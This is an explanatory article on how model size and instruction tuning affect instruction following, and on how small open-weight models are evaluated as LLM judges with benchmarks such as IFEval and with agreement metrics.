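# Model size, instruction following and the accuracy of small judge models

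## What are instruction following, instruction tuning and a judge model?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a prompt asks and meet every stated constraint, such as a word limit or a particular format. Larger models tend to be better at it, though training aimed at this ability changes how much size matters. Instruction following matters in practice because developers now use language models to grade the output of other language models. A model used this way is called a judge, and it has to follow grading instructions.

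### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model is a very large formula full of adjustable numbers. Those numbers are its parameters, and their count is the usual measure of size: a 7B model has seven billion. Training sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, the training procedure runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) actually came next. For a text made of tokens x₁ to x_T, pretraining pushes up the product

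p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, pretrained a 4B model this way on a trillion tokens.

Nothing in that product refers to instructions. A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a question may not be an answer. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) lists repeating the question and making up further questions as typical results.

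*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares how two 13B models answered a multiple-choice question about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds. LLaMA-13B is a base model, and Vicuna-13B is the same model after further training on conversations. The prompt ended with an instruction to output only the answer. LLaMA replied with a sentence about the Federal Reserve buying bonds to increase the money supply, which is relevant but isn't one of the four options. Vicuna replied with option A, that the money supply will increase. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA produced three variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna covered interest rates, inflation and employment. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said the base model GPT-3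 behaves this way because it is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

The further training is called instruction tuning. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, people wrote good responses to real customers' prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Next, people compared several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the main model so that the reward model scored its outputs higher. These steps used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, which is why OpenAI suggested that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had. Some developers use only part of this process, such as Kelly and colleagues,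 who tuned their 4B model only on instructions paired with responses.

Instruction following is appealing because it is more flexible than older methods. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) contrasts it with learning from labelled examples, where a system needs many examples for each task and can then do only that task. A model that follows instructions can attempt a new task from a description.

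### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to test instruction following is to use instructions that a short program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that does this. It has 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum word count, a ban on commas and a requirement to wrap the whole output in JSON (a data format). Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three of these instructions.

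Even these checks are sometimes wrong. If a response should end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting asterisks prevent a plain text match. IFEval therefore reports a strict score, based on the response as it stands, and a loose one. For the loose score, the program tries every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and counts the instruction as followed if any of the eight resulting versions passes. The loose score can therefore pass a response that broke the instruction, such as one that exceeds a word limit only until its first line is removed.

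Accuracy can also be counted in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that a model met, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it met all of them. In 2023, GPT-4's strict scores were 83.57% at the instruction level and 76.89% at the prompt level, while those of Google's PaLM 2 S were 55.76% and 43.07%. The gap grows with the number of constraints per prompt. If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten constraints in a prompt only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

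Program checks leave a lot out. *LIFT* (2026) points out that IFEval's metric ignores the main task, so an essay on the wrong subject can get full marks if it has the right length and keywords. A simple program also can't check whether a text suits a young audience, so researchers use a judge model for constraints like that.

*INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions for a human or model judge to answer. One instruction, split into eight questions, asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative, each opening with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. The benchmark's score is the share of questions across all instructions that are answered "yes". If one review runs to two sentences but the response meets every other requirement, it scores seven out of eight. In *AdvancedIF*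 (2025), a judge also checks each criterion separately, but a response counts only if it meets them all, so the same response would score zero. The best models of November 2025 reached about 75% under that rule.

### What a judge receives and returns

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, treat a judge as a function. Its input is the original request, one or more responses to it, a statement of what kind of verdict to give and, optionally, material to help with grading. Its output is a verdict, often with an explanation. A minimal grading prompt, in the style of a template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), might read:

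> Grade the response below from 1 to 10 for accuracy and clarity.
>
> Question: {question}
>
> Response: {response}
>
> Explain your grade in one or two sentences. Then, on a new line, write "Score:" and a whole number.

A script fills in the two slots, sends the prompt to the judge and searches the reply for the number after "Score:". Grading is therefore partly an instruction-following task, because the script can't record a score if the reply doesn't contain one. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) labels replies without a score "Undefined".

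This prompt scores one response at a time. That requires few judgments, but Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores may miss small differences between responses and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging asks which of two responses is better, sometimes with a tie as a third option. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, from 15 per question for 6 models to 190 for 20. Judges also tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt, so Zheng and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted a win only when the same response was preferred both times.

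In either format, the judge can also be given a reference or a rubric. A reference is a correct answer, or an expert's version, to compare against. A rubric is a set of written criteria, which a rubric checklist turns into separate yes/no questions, as INFOBENCH does. Which one helps more depends on the task. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, an open model, with its written-out reasoning switched off. When judging whether the final answer of a long chain of reasoning was correct, it was right 50% of the time unaided, 47% with a rubric and 79% with a reference. When matching experts' preferences on one set of research reports, its accuracy rose from 56% to 70% with the rubric, but only to 59% with the reference.

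### Where model judges came from

Zheng and colleagues named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and were the first to test it systematically. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then voted on which answers were better. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

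Those figures leave out ties, so random guessing would have scored 50%. With ties counted, agreement on the first-turn questions fell to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, while guessing would score 33%. Agreement also rose from 70% when the two models being compared were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. GPT-4 agreed with humans as often as humans agreed with each other on this test, but part of the high figure came from easy comparisons.

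GPT-4 was proprietary and available only through OpenAI's service. Laddha and colleagues list price and delay as drawbacks of such judges. They add that users must send possibly private data outside their own network, and that the provider can change the model without notice, which makes scores from different months hard to compare. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, avoids the last two problems, and a small one can run on a single graphics processor. Laddha and colleagues set their upper limit at 14B parameters, so a small judge here means an open-weight judge of up to about that size.

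### How to tell whether a judge is any good

Researchers test a judge on responses that already have trusted labels, from people or from a program. Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the labels. It means little unless readers also know the chance level, and even then it can mislead when most of the responses are good.

In a made-up example, two judges grade ten responses. Eight meet every constraint and two contain a violation. Judge A passes all ten. Judge B fails both bad responses but also wrongly fails two good ones.

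| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for passes | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| F1 for violations | 0 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.55 |

By accuracy the two are equal, yet Judge A would be useless for finding violations.

F1 scores a judge on one kind of verdict at a time. For violations, it combines precision (the share of the responses the judge failed that deserved to fail) with recall (the share of the responses that deserved to fail that the judge failed). The formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct verdicts of the chosen kind, FP counts wrong verdicts of that kind, and FN counts the cases the judge missed. Judge B's F1 on violations is 4 / (4 + 2 + 0), or 0.67. The score can depend heavily on which kind is chosen, as Judge A comes out slightly ahead on passes but scores zero on violations. Collot, Fraser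 and colleagues (2025) object to F1 for this reason in *Balanced Accuracy*. They recommend balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good responses that the judge passes and the share of bad ones that it fails.

Cohen's kappa takes a different route and subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same number of passes and fails at random. Judge B passes 60% of responses and 80% deserve to pass, so Pₑ is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.44, or about 0.55. For Judge A, Pₑ equals Pₒ, so kappa is zero. In *AdversaBench* (2026), kappa values from 0.6 to 0.8 count as moderate and higher values as strong.

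The correction can be large in practice. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the raw agreement of 21 judges on MT-Bench exceeded their kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to an even balance of labels, but that seems inconsistent with the formula. Gemini's figures imply a Pₑ of about 0.69, which can only arise when one label dominates. When nearly all the labels are the same, Pₑ is high and kappa can be low even for a judge that handles the hard cases well, which is a known weakness of kappa. Kappas from datasets with different mixes of good and bad responses are therefore not directly comparable.

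Users of a judge often care less about single verdicts than about how it ranks the models. Rank correlations measure how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's tau takes every pair of items, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. A variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties. Spearman's rho uses the squared distance between each item's two positions, so one large misplacement can lower rho more than several small ones. If a judge ranks four models correctly except that it swaps the top two, five of the six pairs agree and tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67, while rho is 0.8. Both measures ignore the scores themselves, so a judge that ranked the models correctly but gave each one two points too many would still get a 1.

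## Does instruction following improve with model size?

Within one family of models, larger ones usually follow instructions better. The gain tends to be large among the smallest models and small above about 10B parameters, where models score almost the same on easy tests such as IFEval. Tuning often matters more than size, and a well-tuned model can follow instructions better than an untuned or older one many times its size.

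### Early experiments that varied size and tuning

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, using ten templates for each. They grouped the datasets into 12 types of task, such as translation and sentiment analysis, then tuned a model on some types and tested it on others. A model that improved on types it was not tuned on must have learned something about following instructions in general. Their main model, FLAN, had 137B parameters and improved on most of the unseen tasks.

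Wei and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models of 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters, tuning each on about 40 tasks. They tested the models on three types of task left out of the tuning: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering factual questions from memory, and commonsense reasoning. Tuning substantially improved the 68B and 137B models but made the 8B, 2B and 422M models worse. They guessed that learning the 40 tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity.

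That result did not hold as a general rule. In 2022, Chung and colleagues at Google tuned two other model families, T5 and PaLM, on 1,836 tasks, and the small models improved too. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tuned each size of T5 (80M, 250M, 780M, 3B and 11B, according to *Transformer models*, 2023) on random subsets of the tasks, from 8 up to the full set. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects that they had kept out of the tuning. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised scores by about the same amount, and only the 80M model peaked before the full set. If that model ran out of capacity, it did so at a hundredth of the size at which FLAN's tuning did harm.

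*INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports figures that separate the two effects. It compares the tuned models, called Flan-T5, with untuned T5 on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The untuned averages below are the tuned averages minus the reported gains.

| Size | Untuned T5 | Flan-T5 | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 18.2 | 47.4 | 29.2 |
| 11B | 21.3 | 50.8 | 29.5 |
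| Gain from size | 3.1 | 3.4 | |

Tuning added about 29 points to T5's score at either size, while nearly quadrupling the size added about three. T5 had unusually large room to improve, though, since the untuned models scored 23% and 25% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Tuning on other data helped much less on the same tests. Vicuna-13B gained only one point over the LLaMA model it came from, and Dolly V2, a 12B model, lost 0.7. Vicuna is clearly better than LLaMA at answering in the form a user asks for, so these tests measure only part of what tuning changes.

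Differences in the number of tasks can't fully explain why tuning harmed FLAN's small models but helped T5's, because the smaller 2021 collection that Wei and colleagues had used also helped a 3B T5. When Longpre and colleagues tuned the model on that collection, it scored 34.8% on MMLU with worked examples in the prompt. Chia and colleagues found a score of 23% for the untuned model, and tuning on the 2022 collection raised it to 52.4%.

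Architecture differed as well. FLAN is a decoder-only model, which reads and writes text in a single left-to-right pass, whereas T5 has one part that reads the whole prompt and another that writes the answer. But PaLM is also decoder-only, and its 8B version gained from tuning. A third, less discussed difference is that Wei and colleagues removed every dataset of the type they were testing from the tuning data, while the later tuning data included plenty of question answering, which helps prepare a model for MMLU. Small models may improve more easily on new questions of a familiar type than on a new type of task. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so the conflict remains partly unexplained.

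The PaLM results also show that enough size can outweigh tuning. Lou and colleagues point out that the untuned 540B PaLM outscored the 8B version tuned on all 1,836 tasks.

### A tuned 1.3B model against an untuned 175B one

OpenAI's best-known result from the same year, by contrast, favoured a smaller model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT models with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. They asked contractors to compare outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the untuned 175B GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions.

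The paper presents that comparison as a chart of win rates against the same baseline, a 175B model trained only to imitate responses written by people. It gives percentages for models of equal size, where people preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), or 71% (±4) when GPT-3 had the worked examples.

The test prompts came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, so they may have suited InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results barely changed.

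A tuned 8B PaLM model lost to the untuned 540B one, but OpenAI's tuned 1.3B model beat its untuned 175B one, probably because the two comparisons measured different things. The PaLM tests had correct answers, many of which depend on knowledge, and larger models have more of it. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted something written. About 57% of their prompts were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. On writing prompts, an untuned model is at a serious disadvantage even if it has more knowledge, because it tends to continue the text instead of answering.

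The type of tuning mattered too. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned the 175B GPT-3 on the FLAN tasks, it did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt. People preferred the 175B InstructGPT to this FLAN-tuned model 78% of the time. The models people preferred were not always more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size.

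When a task has a precise target, model size could explain nearly all of the difference in how well models follow instructions. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether GPT-3 and InstructGPT could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence.

| Approximate size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3B | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7B | 8.7% | 5.4% |
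| 175B | 38.5% | 35.6% |

The tuned model was slightly worse at the two larger sizes. This is one narrow task, but it is closer to a judge's work than brainstorming is, because the model has to read a text, find what is wrong with it and act only on that.

### Scores by size in current models

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) gives IFEval and IFBench scores for five sizes of one open model family. IFBench is a newer benchmark that also checks responses with a program but uses constraints that IFEval lacks. The Gemma 4 models ran in thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering.

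| Model | Parameters | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3B effective, 5B in total | 94.6 | 38.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5B effective, 8B in total | 96.7 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | 97.2 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26B, of which 3.8B active | 98.5 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 98.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 27B | 90.4 | 32.0 |

The "effective" parameter counts for E2B and E4B leave out large tables that the model uses only to look up values for each token. The 26B-A4B model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 3.8B of its parameters for each token.

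On IFEval, the smallest and largest Gemma 4 models are only 4.3 points apart. The failure rate falls proportionally more, from 5.4% to 1.1%, but both scores are already close to the maximum. IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, separates the models much better. Scores rise by 30 points between E4B and 12B, but by only two between 12B and 31B. In this family, the 12B model is small enough to count as a small judge and handles unfamiliar constraints almost as well as the largest model, but the 2B and 4B models don't.

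Even in the previous generation, IFEval scores no longer distinguished larger models from smaller ones. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) lists Gemma 3 4B at 90.2 and Gemma 3 27B at 90.4. The same two models scored 43.6 and 67.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so greater size had clearly improved the larger model in ways that IFEval doesn't measure.

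In independent tests of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, instruction following improved much less with size above 4B. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested five sizes on IFEval. With thinking off, strict prompt-level accuracy was 62.5% at 1.7B, 73.0% at 4B, 75.1% at 8B, 76.5% at 14B and 76.2% at 32B. Accuracy rose by more than ten points from 1.7B to 4B, but only by about three from 4B to 32B. With 541 prompts, each of the higher scores has a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points either way, so the order of the 8B, 14B and 32B models could be due to chance.

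Size still helps on harder tasks. *Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) gave models instructions about video clips. Some instructions had as many as 15 constraints, and some had branches that depended on what happened in the clip. A response passed only if it completed the right task and met every constraint. Gemma 4 E4B passed 19.5% of the time, 26B-A4B 29.7% and 31B 35.4%. Among Qwen3.5 models with thinking off, the pass rate rose from 17.3% at 4B to 19.6% at 9B and 25.2% at 27B.

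The exceptions are mostly mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which uses about 3B parameters per token, passed 22.6% of the time, less often than the 27B model, which uses all of its parameters. Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B also scored slightly below the 8B model in its family. Total size is therefore a poor guide to how well such models score. It is also unclear how much of the gain on this benchmark comes from better instruction following and how much from better video understanding, because a model that misreads the clip will take the wrong branch.

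### Do newer small models match older large ones?

Newer small models often match older, larger ones on these benchmarks. The Gemma 4 report describes E2B as roughly matching Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters, and E2B scores higher on IFEval and IFBench. Scores from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, show a similar pattern. The first four rows below are Qwen's 2026 models, the next four are its older models, and the last two are OpenAI's open models. The Qwen models ran in thinking mode.

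| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 44.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 78.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 72.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 4B (July 2025 version) | 87.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (July 2025 version) | 88.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 88.9 | 61.5 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 88.2 | 65.1 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 88.9 | 69.0 |

The 4B model of 2026 beats the 30B model of 2025 on both tests, and the 9B model beats the 80B one. But the 9B model still scores lower than gpt-oss 120B on IFBench.

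Small Qwen3 models had already outperformed larger models from the previous generation at following instructions. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives strict IFEval scores, with thinking turned off, of 54.5 for Qwen3 0.6B and 68.2 for Qwen3 1.7B. The previous generation's 1.5B and 3B models scored 42.5 and 58.2.

Estimates of how much capability per parameter has improved depend on which parameters are counted and how much computation each model uses. The tenfold figure for Gemma 4 E2B counts only its 2.3B effective parameters, and including all 5B brings it closer to fivefold. E2B also used thinking mode, which Gemma 3 lacks, so it did more computation per answer than its parameter count suggests. Qwen's 30B and 80B models use only about 3B parameters per token, so a 4B model that beats them doesn't use less computation per token, although it needs much less memory.

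Progress also varies by ability. E2B beat Gemma 3 27B on both instruction-following tests but scored lower on MMLU-Pro (60.0 against 67.6). A small new model may follow a prompt's format as well as a large old one and still know less about the subject, which matters if it has to judge whether an answer is correct.

Newer models don't always follow instructions better, either. Qwen reports that Qwen3.5 2B scores 61.2 on IFEval with thinking off, seven points below the older and slightly smaller Qwen3 1.7B. Most of the newer model's advantage at that size appears only when it writes out its reasoning.

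Tuning alone accounts for part of this progress. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes further tuning of Qwen3-32B for company use, which raised the model's strict prompt-level accuracy on an in-house version of IFEval from 68% to 81% without changing its number of parameters. A Qwen3 model with 235B parameters scored 82% on the same test and led by more on a second, looser measure of instruction following (0.66 to 0.58). The developers were tuning for this kind of task and wrote the test themselves, so the gain may not carry over fully to other instructions.

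### Cases where size adds little or does harm

In Meta's Llama 3.1 family (2024), the 405B model has nearly six times as many parameters as the 70B model but followed instructions only slightly better. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested both on prompts with one to 12 constraints, all checked by program. The 70B model met 44.6% of the individual constraints and the 405B model met 46.4%. They met every constraint in 11.6% and 12.4% of prompts, respectively. Unlike the Gemma models on IFEval, neither model scored near the maximum, so a ceiling effect can't explain the small difference.

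Model size was a poor predictor of performance in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026), where scores did not consistently follow size on any of the eight tasks. On the instruction-compliance task, gpt-oss 20B scored 19 out of 40 and gpt-oss 120B scored 16. A model that uses 17 GB of memory scored 33, higher than three that use 60 GB or more, although an 81 GB model had the best score, 36. The three-point gap between the gpt-oss models could be chance, so it is weak evidence that size hurts performance. It is better evidence that someone who picks the larger model without testing it may gain nothing, particularly as the 120B model scored slightly higher on both IFEval and IFBench.

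Larger models can also lose accuracy by writing too much. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models, from 0.5B to 405B parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard datasets. On 115 of the problems, models of up to 10B scored an average of 28 points higher than those of 70B and above. The larger models did better on 715 problems.

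Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small models and four larger ones under different instructions. With the ordinary prompt, the small models averaged 84.4% and the larger ones 40.2%. When told to answer briefly, for example in under 50 words for a mathematics problem, the larger models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1, which cut the gap from 44 points to 15.

The effect varied by dataset:

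| Dataset | Small models' lead, ordinary prompt | Small models' lead, short answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.1 | −7.7 |

The larger models overtook the small ones on two datasets, and asking for brevity didn't help on BoolQ. Hakim suggests that the extra text is useful on BoolQ because the dataset requires a model to combine information from several sentences.

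These figures are hard to interpret because Hakim chose the 115 problems for the small models' better results on them, which guaranteed a gap in their favour. Some of those results will have been luck, which tends not to repeat when the prompt changes, so almost any rewording might have helped the larger models and hurt the small ones a little. The experiment had no neutral rewording to test this. A gain of 26 points is probably too large to be luck alone, but the true effect of brevity is likely smaller. The study makes it plausible that some of the apparent harm from size comes from how a model responds to a vague prompt, and that a clear instruction can remove it.

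### What these comparisons cannot show

Comparing models from different families shows little about the effect of size, because their training data, tuning and architecture also differ. In Vasileva's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro met 22.4% of individual constraints, half the rate of Llama 3.1 70B, although it has about 23 times as many parameters (1.6 trillion, according to the Gemma 4 report). This result doesn't show that its size made it worse. In more than a quarter of its responses, it failed to put its answer inside the required markers, and Vasileva attributes such failures to reasoning that ended up in the scored text.

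A model's score can depend as much on how it is tested as on its size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3 8B 83.0 on IFEval without thinking and 85.0 with it. In the independent test described above, the same model scored 75.1% without thinking and 73.8% with it, so thinking lowered the score instead of raising it. The eight-point gap between the two scores without thinking is larger than the entire gain from 4B to 32B in the independent test. Scores from different reports therefore can't be compared by model size as if they came from one experiment.

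Comparisons within a family are safer, but developers now often tune their small models differently from their large ones. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how Alibaba did this for Qwen3. Alibaba tuned the 32B and 235B models directly on a mixture of responses with and without thinking, then used distillation to train the models from 0.6B to 14B to reproduce the outputs of those two. When the 14B and 32B models score the same on IFEval, this shows that a 14B model can learn to follow these instructions as well as a 32B one, but not that it would have done so without a larger model to learn from.

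## Why would a larger model follow instructions better?

Researchers have offered four main explanations. Larger models may have spare capacity, they may be better at overriding habits, they may learn more in pretraining that tuning can bring out, and their small gains on single constraints may multiply when a prompt contains many. Researchers have directly tested only the habit explanation on models that differ in little except size, and the results were mixed. The capacity explanation began with a comparison of that kind, but later results mostly contradict it. Studies of the other two have mostly used models of one size or from different families.

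### Do small models run out of capacity?

Wei and colleagues suggested that tuning harmed their smaller FLAN models because learning the training tasks left them no room to learn anything else, while a larger model had room left over to learn how to follow instructions in general. They called this "one potential explanation" and did not test it, though textbooks such as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teach it as a possibility.

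Training small models on more tasks mostly makes them better at new ones. If they were running out of capacity, it should make them worse. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) reports that T5 models' scores on unseen tasks kept rising with the number of training tasks, but stopped improving after 64 examples of each. The scores use ROUGE-L, which is based on overlap with a reference answer. A wider range of tasks also made up for a nearly fourfold difference in size. T5-large, which has about 780M parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, while the 3B model scored 48.4 after training on 128.

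Too little variety in the training tasks could also explain FLAN's result. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained models to rewrite strings of symbols, which let them control exactly how many different instructions a model saw. The models could handle new instructions once the training set was diverse enough, even with very few examples of each training instruction. If small models need more variety than large ones, which is a guess, a lack of variety would explain why only FLAN's small models got worse.

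The choice of test may also have contributed. One of the three task types in FLAN's size experiment was commonsense reasoning, often posed as sentence completion, which pretraining already teaches. Even at 137B, tuning improved only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks. A small model could have lost points here because tuning changed what it had learned in pretraining, whether or not it had spare capacity. *CLASS-IT* (2025) suggests something similar for very small models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Tuning helped them somewhat when it was followed by further training on a specific task, but the benefit was less clear without that training. The paper's tentative explanation is that tuning changes such small models so much that they lose some of their general language ability.

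### Are larger models better at overriding habits?

Training makes some outputs far more likely than others. When a prompt contains a glowing film review and asks for its sentiment, "positive" is the obvious continuation, and an instruction to write something else has to overcome that tendency. If larger models give more weight to the instruction, they should outperform smaller models most when the instruction is unusual.

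*Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the words a model had to use as labels while keeping the task the same.

| Type of instruction | Label for a positive review | Label for a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | positive | negative |
| Neutral | foo | bar |
| Reversed | negative | positive |

The experiments used nine datasets with two possible labels each, so guessing scores 50%. Each type of instruction was also tested with other labels, such as "1" and "0" or "yes" and "no" for the natural and reversed types. The prompts contained no worked examples, so a model could learn the mapping only from the instruction.

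Larger models generally did better with natural and neutral labels. Models with up to 30B parameters scored lower with neutral labels than with natural ones, but the gap tended to shrink with size and nearly vanished for OpenAI's strongest models of the time. So far, the results fit the habit explanation.

When the labels were reversed, scores showed no consistent trend with model size. They rose with size for Vicuna and OpenAI's models, fell for Meta's OPT-IML models, and fell and then rose again for Flan-T5. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML also scored well below 50%, which means they often applied the usual labels despite the instruction.

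A little algebra shows how a better model can get a worse score on this test. Suppose a model classifies a share c of the reviews correctly and, independently, obeys the reversal a share f of the time. It gives the required label when it does both or neither, so its accuracy is

cf + (1 − c)(1 − f).

If f is 20%, raising c from 60% to 90% lowers accuracy from 44% to 26%. The model now reads reviews better but still usually gives the ordinary label, so more of its answers count as wrong. If f then rises to 60%, accuracy rises to 58%. Flan-T5's curve would have this shape if reading ability improved before instruction following, though Li and colleagues did not measure the two separately.

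Even the strongest models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, averaged only about 50% when the instruction swapped a dataset's original label names, though the results varied widely between tasks. On film reviews, the swap raised ChatGPT's accuracy by one point and lowered GPT-4's by five. On SICK, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy fell by 96 and 99 points, so they must have ignored the swap almost every time. Li and colleagues suggest that reversing the labels is harder when the task takes more reasoning.

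Asking the models to think step by step raised ChatGPT and GPT-4 clearly above 50%. The larger Vicuna and OPT-IML models now outperformed the smaller ones but still scored below 50%. GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points lower than it did with natural labels.

The Flan-T5 results are the best evidence about size, because the model's five versions, from 80M to 11B parameters, share an architecture and tuning data. The OpenAI models are weaker evidence because their training differed and OpenAI had not published all their sizes. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may handle reversed labels better. The problem still matters for judges, since a rubric may reward something a judge was trained to mark down.

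### Does tuning bring out what pretraining already taught?

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, pretraining teaches a model nearly everything it needs to follow instructions, and tuning only gets the model to use it. If so, larger models would follow instructions better because they learned more in pretraining. The hypothesis also predicts that very little tuning is enough, even tuning of an unusual kind.

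Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested whether models could learn to follow instructions from deficient training. They tuned two 7B base models, Llama-2 and OLMo, on 1,030 ordinary pairs of instructions and responses. They also made versions with deficient training, and a judge model compared these with the properly tuned ones. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

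| Training | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without their instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models tuned on responses alone, without instructions, came close to models tuned on both. A model tuned only on poems could give a sensible prose answer to a question about how US states got their names. Models tuned on chess games were the exception, and answered almost everything with a chess game.

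The base models could apparently match responses to instructions before any tuning. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gave an instruction's real response a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. Base Llama-2 did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after ordinary tuning. It probably gave both responses a lower probability than text that wasn't a response, such as a further question, which would explain why it didn't follow instructions well.

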